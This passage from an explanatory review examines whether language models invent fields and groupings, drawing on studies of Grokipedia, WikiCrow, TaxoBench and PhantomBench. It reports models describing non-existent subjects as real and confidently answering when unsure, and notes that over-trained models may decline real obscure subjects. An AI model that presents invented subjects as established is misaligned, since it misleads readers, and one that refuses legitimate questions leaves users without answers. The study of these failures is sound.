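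The most revealing example is a post defending an article called "Northern English nationalism" in a debate about whether to delete it. The post, which appears to be machine-written, described a "visible, growing movement". It conceded that the movement didn't always use the exact phrase in the title, but argued that it could still exist without doing so: "Movements evolve before they're neatly labelled". The post cited TikTok campaigns, the revival of dialects and the use of regional symbols as evidence, and complained that Wikipedia had articles on comparable movements elsewhere in England.

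This argument has some merit, since things often exist before they are named, but Wikipedia would still need a published source. Even without that requirement, the evidence is weak, because people can want to save a dialect without wanting a nation. Each item may be real, and it may make sense to discuss them together, but the defence depended on their being parts of one political movement and cited no source for that.

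The guide lists this example under a habit of style, the "it isn't just this, it's that" construction, not as a case of an invented subject. It is also unclear whether a model came up with the grouping, since a person may have believed in the movement, written the article and asked a chatbot to defend it. In that case, the model contributed a fluent argument for a grouping that its user already wanted to keep.

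Editors chose these examples because they illustrate a sign clearly, so the examples prove that such sentences reach Wikipedia but can't show how often. Measuring the rate would require a random sample of model-written articles and, ideally, a matching sample written by people. The guide suggests that web search hasn't removed the problem, since it describes newer chatbots that attach their own superficial analysis to a named source, whether or not the source contains anything similar. A claim attributed to a named source looks better supported than one that begins "experts argue", so this version may be harder to catch.

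### What have studies of Grokipedia measured?

Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, contains much more text than any of these reviews examined. Its model, Grok, writes and revises the articles, and readers can suggest corrections but can't edit. Researchers have mostly compared it with Wikipedia, looking at how much text the two share and what they cite.

Much of Grokipedia's text originally came from Wikipedia. Shortly after the launch, Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that its articles were often copied almost entirely from Wikipedia and were more poorly sourced where they differed. Hadad and colleagues accordingly treat Grokipedia as a generative layer on top of Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, summarise a comparison by Mohammadi and Yasseri in which about a third of Grokipedia's articles closely resembled their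 Wikipedia counterparts and the rest differed substantially. More recent versions seem to depend less on Wikipedia's text.

This overlap makes Grokipedia a poor place to measure invented groupings. Where Grok copied an article, it also copied headings that human editors had chosen and argued over. Mehdizadeh and colleagues report that rewritten articles in Hadad and colleagues' data from the launch version often kept the original narrative structure too. So a study that found few invented headings in Grokipedia might be measuring the work of Wikipedia's editors rather than Grok's.

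In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared the sources cited by Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using Wikipedia editors' ratings of frequently discussed sources. Sources rated "generally reliable" made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations, a share 39% smaller than Wikipedia's in relative terms. "Generally unreliable" sources made up 5.4%, a share 86% larger than Wikipedia's. Most citations on both sites fell outside these two ratings. The contrast was sharper among Grokipedia articles without the licence that marks text adapted from Wikipedia, 11.7% of which cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles.

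An October 2026 revision of *Epistemic Substitution* gives the most recent figures. In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects, starting from the Wikipedia pages with the most revisions. They used a model to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type of source, and checked its labels against those of a second model and two human coders.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
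|---|---|---|
| Average words per article | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Average citations per article | 336.7 | 257.5 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Standard deviation of that rate | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| News sources, share of all citations | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic sources, share in history and society articles | 36% | 14% |
| Academic sources, share in science and technology articles | 35% | 25% |

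Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's and had fewer citations. Their citations increased much more steadily with length, by about 21 for every additional 1,000 words. Wikipedia's rate varied widely from article to article, as one would expect under a policy that doesn't require a footnote for every claim.

These figures describe sourcing, not groupings. Mehdizadeh and colleagues didn't check whether each citation supports its sentence, and they stress that their categories don't rank quality. The figures relate to groupings at most indirectly. The reviews and surveys that could show that a field exists, or that its members agree, are mostly academic sources. An encyclopedia that cites fewer academic sources has less of this evidence, but it may also make fewer claims that need it.

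Saeed and Razniewski tested Grokipedia's accuracy against their own LLMpedia on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects. A judging model found support in Wikipedia for 79.1% of the claims it sampled from Grokipedia and 86.0% of those from LLMpedia. It judged 1.8% of the Grokipedia claims and 0.8% of the LLMpedia claims false. Yet Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's than LLMpedia's was. Grokipedia's articles were also more than three times as long, so they probably contained more detail that Wikipedia lacks. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a generated article by how much it reads like an encyclopedia. Chatbots now cite Grokipedia, which could spread any invented groupings it contains.

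### Does WikiCrow show that models can do better than people?

The strongest contrary evidence comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that works on automating science. Its system WikiCrow writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes, using the full text of research papers. *PaperQA2*, FutureHouse's 2024 announcement of the underlying search system, reports that WikiCrow's articles were more accurate on average than Wikipedia's. Biologists at PhD or postdoctoral level judged the articles without knowing which source each came from. Bayer (2024), in a research newsletter for Wikipedia editors, reported that WikiCrow was also less prone to reasoning errors than human editors.

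Errors of reasoning presumably include improper links like those found in STORM's articles, so this result is a useful corrective to the STORM review, which lacked a human comparison. Here the humans did worse. FutureHouse tested its own product, but it used blind expert judging, which is a stronger method than most of the studies above used. The system had also improved quickly. *WikiCrow*, which describes an earlier version, reported a rate of about 9% for incorrect statements or inferences, and FutureHouse expected that figure to fall.

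WikiCrow's subjects may explain part of its success. FutureHouse took them from the 19,255 human protein-coding genes recognised by the HGNC, the committee that approves names for human genes. An outside body had therefore already established that each subject exists, what it is called and where it ends. Articles on different genes can also follow much the same plan. The task never requires deciding whether scattered papers amount to a subject, which is the decision that goes wrong in the checking-fatigue overview.

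But well-defined subjects can't be the whole explanation. A typhoon and a town in Hawaii are well defined too, and STORM still made connections about them that its sources didn't. A model writing about a real gene could also describe three unconnected papers on it as "a growing field". The difference between WikiCrow and STORM may come partly from the material, since WikiCrow read research papers while STORM read web pages, and partly from the design, since FutureHouse optimised its search system for factual accuracy. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same system on genes and on poorly defined subjects, such as public trust in chatbots, and have specialists judge both sets of articles without knowing their source.

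Human editors might also have done worse than WikiCrow simply because few people look after Wikipedia's gene articles. According to FutureHouse, only 3,639 of the human protein-coding genes had Wikipedia articles that were longer and better than stubs. WikiCrow's advantage might be smaller on subjects that attract many careful editors.

### What happens when the model chooses the subject?

Nearly all these tests used subjects that somebody else had already recognised. STORM and the deep research agents wrote about the subjects of existing Wikipedia articles, WikiCrow worked from an official list, and the matched comparisons of Grokipedia left out any article without a Wikipedia counterpart. Under those conditions, a model can still invent a grouping within an article, but not the article's subject.

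In LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski gave each model only one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The rest came from links in the articles the model wrote. A filtering model removed a linked phrase only if it positively judged the phrase unsuitable. If an article on chatbots had linked to "checking fatigue", that phrase could easily have become the subject of its own article.

Three models started from the same point and wrote about 120,000 articles each, but only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three collections. Which subjects such an encyclopedia covers therefore depends heavily on which model wrote it. The low overlap doesn't mean the other subjects were invented, because there are far more real subjects than any of the models could cover.

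Wikipedia had articles on 567 of 1,000 subjects sampled at random from the largest collection. The researchers found usable evidence for 311 of the other 433 on a list of 133 vetted websites, and none for the remaining 122. It would be sensible to look for invented fields and schools among those 122, although most may be obscure people or places that the vetted sites don't cover. The researchers' claim-by-claim checks wouldn't settle whether the articles present invented fields or schools, because the checks didn't include section headings.

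Saeed and Razniewski have published all the articles and verdicts, so other researchers could try to count how often the articles present new groupings as established. They would need to pick out the subjects described as fields, schools or movements and have specialists search for published uses of each name. For comparison, they would need to do the same for a sample of Wikipedia articles, since human editors also create pages like "2019–2021 Persian Gulf crisis".

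## Do models sort papers into the categories that experts use?

Experts who review a research area also have to choose headings, and many publish a diagram showing which papers belong under each one. Several research groups have given the same papers to language models and compared the models' categories with the experts'. In these tests the categories usually didn't match, so readers can't assume that a heading in a generated overview also appears in a published review. But people who did the same task also disagreed with the experts, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

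### How TaxoBench works

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these comparisons in *TaxoBench*. They started with more than 200 surveys (articles that review the published work on a topic) of research on large language models and kept 72 that were highly cited, had a clear scope and included a diagram of their categories. Annotators copied each diagram and worked out where the cited papers belonged in it, 3,815 papers in all. The average survey had 53 papers in 14 categories.

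The categories form a tree, with the survey's topic at the top and narrower headings below it. One survey of AI agents, for example, has a planning branch that splits into external, in-context and multi-stage methods. The experts' trees had an average of 4.86 levels, counting the topic as one.

The benchmark has two settings. In the first, a deep research agent receives only the topic and must find and sort the papers. In the second, a model receives the titles and abstracts of exactly the papers in the expert's diagram and only has to sort them. The second setting is closer to the checking-fatigue example, where the user supplied the papers.

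### How many of the experts' papers did agents find?

Zhang and colleagues tested seven deep research agents in November and December 2025. The best, OpenAI's o3-based agent, found 20.92% of the papers the experts had cited, and the worst found about 3%. In a later test of three newer agents, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max found the most, 25.14%. But it listed an average of 171 papers per topic, and the experts had cited only 8% of them.

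These figures make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. The o3 agent listed about 35 papers per topic, while the experts' sets averaged 53, so it could have found only about two-thirds of them even if every paper it listed had matched. A paper that the expert left out may also be relevant. The agents didn't all receive the same instructions, either. Three of the weaker ones could list only papers available on one preprint server, and a template error in the instructions for Google's agent placed every topic in the field of "LLM alignment".

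Even with these allowances, the agents missed most of the work that experts considered central, so they have weak grounds for saying how a field divides or what most of its researchers think.

### How to measure agreement between two groupings

Two people can sort the same papers into different numbers of categories with different names, so there may be no obvious way to match one person's categories to the other's. The Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) avoids this problem by ignoring the names and using only whether, for each pair of papers, each person put both papers in the same category.

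Suppose an expert sorts six papers into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and a model sorts them into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The calculation takes four steps:

1. The expert put six pairs together: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6. The model put three together: 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. They have two pairs in common, 1–2 and 5–6.
2. Some overlap would occur by chance. Six papers make 15 possible pairs, so random sorting into categories of these sizes would give 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2 common pairs on average.
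3. The formula takes the average of the two totals as the maximum, which is (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5.
4. ARI is the overlap beyond chance divided by the most there could be: (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2), or about 0.24.

A score of 1 means that the two groupings are identical, and 0 is the level expected by chance. The expert and the model agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%, if we also count the pairs that both kept apart, but the score corrected for chance is only 0.24.

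We can't tell from a low ARI whether a model misunderstood the papers or used narrower headings than the expert. In the example, the model mixed the expert's categories by putting papers 3 and 4 together. If it had instead sorted the papers into {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5} and {6}, it would have divided the expert's categories more finely without mixing them, but its ARI would still be only 0.375.

### How did the models' categories differ?

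When Zhang and colleagues gave eight models the experts' papers, average ARI ranged from about 22% to 35%. (They report ARI as a percentage, so the worked example would score 24%.) Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-5 scored highest. Switching from low to high reasoning effort raised ARI for three models and lowered it for five, so more reasoning didn't reliably bring a model's categories closer to the expert's.

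Most of the models divided the papers more finely than the experts did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was the clearest case, averaging 28 categories per survey, twice as many as the experts. At its low setting, 43.5% of its categories held a single paper, compared with 17% of the experts'. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro tended to divide the papers less finely than the experts, averaging 11 categories per survey, with only 5% holding a single paper.

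A category with only one paper is a likely starting point for an invented field. For a survey of language-model agents in financial trading, an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, made a category called "Feature-Enhanced Return Prediction Models" and put one paper in it. The plural makes the category sound like a line of research, though as a heading in an outline it is merely narrow. The models in this test produced only outlines, so the test didn't measure how often they would go on to describe such a category as an established approach.

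The models' trees were also shallower than the experts'. Zhang and colleagues pooled 70 runs from two generations of models, and every run had an average depth between 2.99 and 3.97 levels, compared with 4.86 for the experts. The instructions included an example tree with three levels, which could have made the models' trees shallower, so they repeated the test on four older models with a five-level example. This added less than one level.

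Telling the models to build about five levels worked better for three of the four. GPT-5 matched the experts' average depth exactly, but two-thirds of its categories then held only one paper, and its ARI fell from 29% to 15%. It had added levels by splitting categories further, while the experts' extra levels also grouped narrow topics under broader ones.

Adding a summary of each paper to its title and abstract didn't help the models much. Most of the older models that Zhang and colleagues tested moved further from the experts' categories, and several made more categories. More detail about individual papers may give a model more reasons to separate them, but it doesn't show which differences researchers treat as important.

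### Were papers in the wrong place, or did the categories have different names?

ARI ignores names, so Zhang and colleagues also devised a path measure, which compares the chain of headings above each paper. If an expert's chain runs from AI agents to planning to external methods, and a model's runs from AI agents to planning, the first two headings match and the third is missing. A small language model scores how much two headings differ in meaning. The measure adds up these differences, plus 1 for each missing level, and the paper's score is 1 / (1 + total). The model's chain here has two correct headings but lacks the third, so it would score 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

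All the models scored between 28% and 30% on this measure. These scores are almost uninformative, because a tree that puts every paper into one category scored 27.49%. The models' shallow trees lost so many points for missing levels that their scores barely differed. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues cut the experts' trees to the depth of the models' trees and compared them again. Scores rose to between 32% and 42%.

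They then ran a control to find out what raised the score. They took three-level versions of the experts' trees, kept every heading, and shuffled the papers among the categories at random. A paper about an agent's memory might now sit under tool creation, so the result would be useless to a reader. The shuffled trees still scored 77.29%. Older models' trees scored only 38% to 42% against the same three-level trees, even though the models had tried to put each paper in a suitable category.

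The path measure therefore mainly penalises headings that differ from the expert's, and only slightly penalises misplaced papers. The models' low scores are evidence that they made different categories, with different names and a different arrangement, but not that they misunderstood the papers.

This is the study's most relevant result on invented groupings, because it shows that models given an expert's papers generally don't reproduce the expert's headings. But a heading that differs from the expert's may still be a name that other researchers already use, or even the one that most of them use, and the benchmark doesn't check for that.

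### How well do people agree?

Two annotators who knew the research area also sorted the papers from ten of the surveys. They worked separately from the same titles and abstracts as the models, and they didn't see the experts' diagrams. Zhang and colleagues could then compare people, models and experts on the same ten surveys:

| Comparison | ARI | Path measure |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 22.92% | 50.56% |
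| Annotators with the expert | 46.27% | 53.91% |
| Models with the expert | 35.76% | 28.21% |
| Models with one another | 46.04% | 47.82% |

By ARI, the models agreed with the experts more than the two annotators agreed with each other. The annotators averaged 46.27% against the experts, but one scored 69.55% and the other 23.00%. If the study had used only the second annotator, the models would have appeared better than people. A competent person can evidently sort papers very differently from a survey's author, so a model's low ARI is poor evidence that its grouping is bad.

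The path measure gives almost the opposite result. The annotators scored nearly twice as high as the models and did better on all ten surveys. Cutting the experts' trees to match narrowed the gap, but the annotators still averaged 54.09%, compared with 40.81% for the model with the best ARI on these surveys. The annotators' trees were also about as deep as the experts', although nobody had told the annotators how many levels to make.

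The two people often disagreed about which papers belonged together, but they arranged and named their categories more like the experts did. This may be because they regularly read surveys in this area and had learned how such surveys are usually organised. That knowledge would give people an advantage on any test that rewards conventional headings. It would also help someone writing a reference article, where conventional headings are less likely to mislead.

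Categories with different names can contain the same papers. The survey of AI agents has categories called "Tool Creation", "Tool Employment" and "Tool Planning". A person who sorted the same papers independently called the categories "Tool Development", "Tool Utilization" and "Tool Strategy", and put exactly the same papers in each. All six names describe the papers reasonably well.

Measured by ARI, the models agreed with one another about twice as much as the annotators did. The experiment could have caused part of this difference, because every model received the same instructions and appears in the pool at two settings. Still, when several chatbots produce the same heading, their agreement is weak evidence that researchers use it, because the chatbots may have learned similar habits from similar training text.

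The experts' categories also overlap. Some surveys put a paper in several categories, and Zhang and colleagues had to keep only one of them to calculate ARI. A judging model found overlap between neighbouring categories in 75.9% of the models' trees. The researchers ran a similar check on the experts' trees, using a program that compares the meanings of headings, and found overlap in 80.6%. Because the two checks weren't identical, the results don't show that the experts' categories overlap more than the models', but they give no reason to think the experts' categories overlap less.

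Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Each survey supplies only one expert grouping, although others might be equally valid. All 72 surveys are about language models, a young research area, so its vocabulary may be less settled than that of older fields. The human comparison used two people and ten surveys. Stronger models have replaced most of those in the study, although the gap in depth persisted across the two generations of models tested.

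These surveys are well known. The annotators were told not to look them up and to flag any whose structure they remembered, but they could have absorbed a scheme without remembering its source. The models' training text may also have included the surveys, which would make the models' failure to reproduce the experts' headings a little more surprising.

### What have other comparisons with surveys found?

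*TAXOALIGN* (Lahiri, Hou and Sanyal, 2025) covers a wider range of subjects. Its categories come from the section headings of 460 surveys in a leading computer science journal, with 80 conference surveys added as a further test. A program discarded standard headings such as "Introduction" and "Conclusion". In a manual check of ten surveys, its only errors came from general headings such as "Two sea changes in Natural Language Processing", which the survey's authors hadn't included in their own scheme of categories. Experts, too, write some headings only to organise an article.

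Most existing methods produced far too many headings. Lahiri and colleagues ran STORM's outlining stage on a small OpenAI model and gave it the surveys' references. Its outlines were about six times the size of the experts', by a measure based on the number of links between headings. A model that received only the topic produced outlines much closer in size to the experts', but its headings matched theirs poorly in other ways.

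Lahiri and colleagues then built a system, TaxoAlign, which trains a small model on the structure of 400 of the surveys. A stronger model checks each heading against extracts from the papers. The resulting trees were less than twice the size of the experts'. Three annotators rated 20 of them for similarity to the experts' trees, with averages of 3.17 out of 5 for structure and 2.62 for content. A competing system, AutoSurvey, scored 2.17 and 2.25. Training on examples seems to have taught the model the usual size of an expert's tree better than it taught the model which headings an expert would choose.

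An example in *TAXOALIGN* also shows that an expert's headings may not be the best-known ones. A survey on generating images of people divides the methods into data-driven, knowledge-guided and hybrid. TaxoAlign's tree instead lists techniques, including pose transfer, virtual try-on and diffusion models. The evaluation treats the survey's headings as correct, but "diffusion models" is an established name, while the three-way division may be the survey's own. A newcomer looking for search terms might find the model's list more useful.

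*Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduces another collection of expert schemes, with 156 schemes covering about 11,600 papers. Three methods that relied only on a language model had an ARI between 0.9% and 8.8%, while the researchers' own method reached 19.1%. Their method has a model summarise each paper from several angles, such as its research problem or method, and then groups papers with similar summaries. These scores are lower than those in TaxoBench, but the papers, models and instructions were different, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

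Zhu and colleagues also compared their system's scheme for research on compressing language models with an expert's. The top-level categories largely matched. Both schemes used common technical terms such as quantization, pruning and distillation, and the system misplaced only one paper. The subtopics differed, and the researchers, who were judging their own system, describe its versions as "alternative yet valid". In their wider evaluation, six raters, three of them language models, agreed only weakly about the quality of the category trees (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement).

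If this example is typical, a model's broad headings are often names that researchers already use, and its narrower ones are more often its own. If so, a reader who wants to check an overview quickly might start with the subheadings. One example can't establish this pattern, but it is plausible, because a word like "quantization" will have appeared in thousands of papers in a model's training data, and the model has far less to guide it when it divides one technique into four kinds.

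### Can a model's own categories be as good as a researcher's?

Researchers often make new categories because nobody has sorted the material before. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, studied this work in software engineering, using bug reports, program code and program logs rather than research papers. They compared automatic methods with eight category schemes that other researchers had made by reading through such material. Two of those schemes had taken 328 hours to make.

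The study tested two methods, each with five language models. In TnT-LLM, a model summarises each item, then repeatedly drafts and revises the categories. CLIMB groups similar items by calculation, and a model then names the groups. Both methods were given the number of levels and categories in the human scheme, so the test gives little evidence about whether models would choose a sensible number themselves. Even so, TnT-LLM produced an average of 307 headings for a set of discussions about quantum software, where the researchers had used 92.

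Three judging models rated the schemes on 12 criteria, using a five-point scale. TnT-LLM's average was almost identical to that of the human schemes, while CLIMB's was about one point lower. CLIMB did worst at keeping categories distinct. The researchers had a "Timeout Issues" category for a program that failed because it couldn't reach a server. CLIMB had two categories that seemed to fit, "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness".

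Nakashima and colleagues used models to judge the schemes, but also had two people rate a sample of them. The models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, which reduces the concern about using models as judges. However, agreement between the two people ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 depending on the material, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate test, models sorted items about as consistently into TnT-LLM's categories as into the human categories.

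This is good evidence that a model can make clear and usable categories. Nakashima and colleagues add that categories unlike the human ones might contain insights that the researchers had overlooked. The 12 criteria include clarity, overlap and coverage, but not whether anyone else uses the category. That criterion was unnecessary because the purpose was to make a new scheme.

### Does matching an expert make a heading established?

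If a model reproduces an expert's heading, that heading has at least one published source, but the survey's authors may have made the division only for their own article. TaxoBench would still give the heading full marks, and would penalise a different heading that many other researchers use.

A better test for invented groupings would compare each heading with a wide range of publications instead of a single survey. Some systems already draw on more than one author's view when they make their categories. For example, *InsightRAG* (2026) uses what researchers write about each other's work in related-work sections.

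The test would also need some collections of papers that don't belong together. Somebody had already recognised the subject of every survey, as in most tests of encyclopedia articles, so a model that treats every collection as having a subject will always be right. None of these comparisons lets a model answer that some papers share a topic but don't form a field.

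## Do models describe subjects that do not exist?

Someone who asks for an encyclopedia article called "Checking fatigue" presupposes that the subject exists. The tests of encyclopedia writing and paper sorting rarely required models to challenge such a presupposition, because nearly all the subjects were real. When other researchers asked models about things that don't exist, the models often described them.

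### How could a title produce a field?

The suspected process has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. The title presupposes a subject. No experiment is needed to show this. A request for "the main schools of checking fatigue" presupposes even more.
2. The model accepts the presupposition, even if it would have rejected it when asked outright. Several experiments support this for short questions.
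3. The model writes a complete article instead of declining or asking what the user means. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, and some research agents have instructions that leave little room for anything else.
4. The model describes the subject as an established field, because that is how encyclopedia articles about research usually begin. This is a plausible guess, and none of the experiments below tests it.

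### How did PhantomBench make its names?

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested the second step with 62,411 names of things that apparently don't exist. They made them by recombining parts of real names from 17 collections covering medicine, science, law, events, creative works and places.

To make up technical terms, a program replaced half the words in a real term with words from other terms or with blends of two words. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To make up names for events and other things, it joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase, such as "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" for a conference. Some of the results are clumsy, but others, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike", could pass for real.

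The program then searched for four capitalizations of each name in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents that includes web pages, books and academic papers. It discarded any name with an exact match, which removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen also removed some of the names that shared a pattern, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 named things.

In effect, the filter checked whether each name appeared in print. More than a quarter of the candidates did, although a program had assembled them without regard to meaning. A heading that a model makes up from familiar words could also match a printed phrase by coincidence, so a match alone doesn't show that researchers use the phrase for the works under the heading.

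The filter can miss names coined after 2023, when the collection ends, and names with slightly different wording. Jung and Gonen checked a sample of 2,260 names in two other ways. A model with Google Search flagged 4.6% as existing, and 6.9% had a reworded version in Dolma. Leaving out either group barely changed the results.

### How often did models describe the invented things?

Jung and Gonen asked whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the answers. Answers that expressed doubt, pointed out a problem, requested context or addressed a revised question counted as abstentions. All others counted as hallucinations, since nobody can give true details about a thing that doesn't exist. On a sample of 120 answers, Gemini's labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as closely as the annotators'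 labels agreed with one another.

Six small open models answered questions about the full set. They described a non-existent thing in 33.4% of their answers to questions about its meaning, but said it existed in only 16.2% of their answers when asked directly. Across all four kinds of question, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of its answers and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%.

Newer and larger models took a shorter version of the test, with 1,060 terms and 1,200 named things. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the invented thing as real.

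| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Named things: does it exist? | Named things: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 4.7 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 10.4 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 8.7 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 9.0 | 30.8 |

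Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest models tested, explained the meaning of more than 40% of the invented terms, although it accepted only about 6% of them when asked directly. It did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on both questions about meaning, by about 5 percentage points for terms and 12 for named things. Larger models did not always do better either. Llama 3.3 70B explained about half of the invented terms, nearly twice as many as the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

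The gap between the two questions is consistent with presupposition being a cause, but the questions also differ in other ways. "Does it exist?" raises the possibility that it doesn't, and "no" is a complete answer. Questions about dates also presuppose existence, yet Llama 3.1 8B made up answers to only 1.4% of them on the full set, compared with 10.0% for the direct question.

Jung and Gonen suggest that the range of possible answers also affects hallucination. A date has to be specific, while many different explanations of a term can sound right. Models hallucinated more on open questions about a term's origin, uses or related ideas than on questions about dates and places. If this is correct, requests for encyclopedia articles are among the riskiest, because almost any plausible text would fit.

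Models also answered somewhat more often when an invented name looked more natural. The correlations were weak, about 0.2, but had the same direction in all seven models Jung and Gonen compared. A heading that a model coins for an article will usually sound much more natural than "entermolecule chemistry".

Jung and Gonen read 64 answers in which a model abstained and found false or invented details in 11 of them. In one, Qwen 3 8B wrote that no "Delta Air train crash" appeared to be well documented, then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had grounded a plane. A generated overview could make the same mistake by calling a name nonstandard and then listing the main figures in the field.

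### Does a stronger presupposition make the problem worse?

*PHANTOMBENCH* changes the whole question when it moves from whether something exists to what it means. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) provides a more direct test by measuring accuracy on false claims at five levels of presupposition, from none to very strong. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on false claims fell from 72.7% at the lowest level to 15.5% at the highest. With reasoning, Qwen 3 32B's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 52.9%.

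Reasoning improved both models' accuracy at every level but didn't remove the decline. This is good evidence that wording alone can make a model accept a false claim. But the claims were statements about the world, and neither model had to decide whether a group of papers was a field.

Anthropic's false-premise test similarly compares direct and indirect questions. A model has to reject the same premise when asked "Does X exist?" and when asked "How is X usually applied?" Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes it as dishonest to reject the premise when asked the first question but accept it when asked the second. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on this test, and Mythos 5 came second.

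*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card from April 2026, gives figures for three earlier models. Claude Mythos Preview consistently rejected 80.0% of the premises, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%. These models were much more capable than the small ones in PhantomBench's main test, yet the best of them failed on one premise in five. Anthropic deliberately made the test hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be lower.

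BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions by Peter Gostev, comes closer to the problem of invented groupings because its questions combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results for 88 configurations from early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, the highest share, and the lowest share was 2%. The best OpenAI and Google models in the comparison each rejected 48%.

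Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, so its own score warrants some caution. But such a wide spread in scores suggests that developers can train models to challenge bad questions. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help here, and it made several model families worse. Arena suggests that this is because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use the extra reasoning to build an answer. In the presupposition study, reasoning did help the models tested, so it may help a model check a factual claim without helping it notice that a question makes no sense.

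### What does it cost to decline?

A model could get a perfect score on PhantomBench by declining every question, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real things whose names occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models declined far more often on the invented names. But the three that did best on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more often on real ones. Their better scores may partly reflect a general tendency to decline questions.

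Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer about invented names and about real names that occurred no more than 15 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the two rates had a correlation of 0.777. The correlation between the rates for invented and common names was only 0.306. A model working from memory may therefore treat a small but real specialty much as it treats a made-up one. If its developers train it to decline more often, it may leave out subjects that a good encyclopedia should cover.

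Checking for false assumptions can also do harm. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking lowers performance on general questions. In one of its set-ups, a model first decides whether a question contains a false assumption. If it decides that there is one, the next instruction states this as fact and asks the model to explain it. When the model has decided wrongly, it has to explain an error that the question doesn't contain. In an encyclopedia, the equivalent would be an article that denies the existence of a real field.

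### Why might training favour an answer?

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation based on how developers score models. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none, so the model should always guess. If the test also took away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would earn an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model should abstain.

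They also trace the errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. For such facts, they argue that the hallucination rate after this stage should be at least the share that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

That result doesn't fully apply to research fields, because fields do leave patterns, such as reviews and conferences. But a model's training data will contain very little about an obscure group of papers, and almost nothing saying that the group is *not* a field. It will also contain a huge number of encyclopedia articles, nearly all about subjects that exist.

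Later training can add to the pressure, because developers often adjust models towards answers that people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. For example, "an established field of research" sounds more confident than "five papers that I have put together".

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. If the proof is right, better scoring can't remove the problem completely, though the proof doesn't establish how common any particular error has to be. The same paper cites evidence that larger models have usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This fits the PhantomBench results, where models rejected many names when asked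 directly but explained them when asked what they meant.

Anthropic says that it trains its models to decline when they aren't confident, and one of its measures subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Even so, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which that model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. These results are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' account, but they don't show that scoring is the cause.

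### What happens in longer reports?

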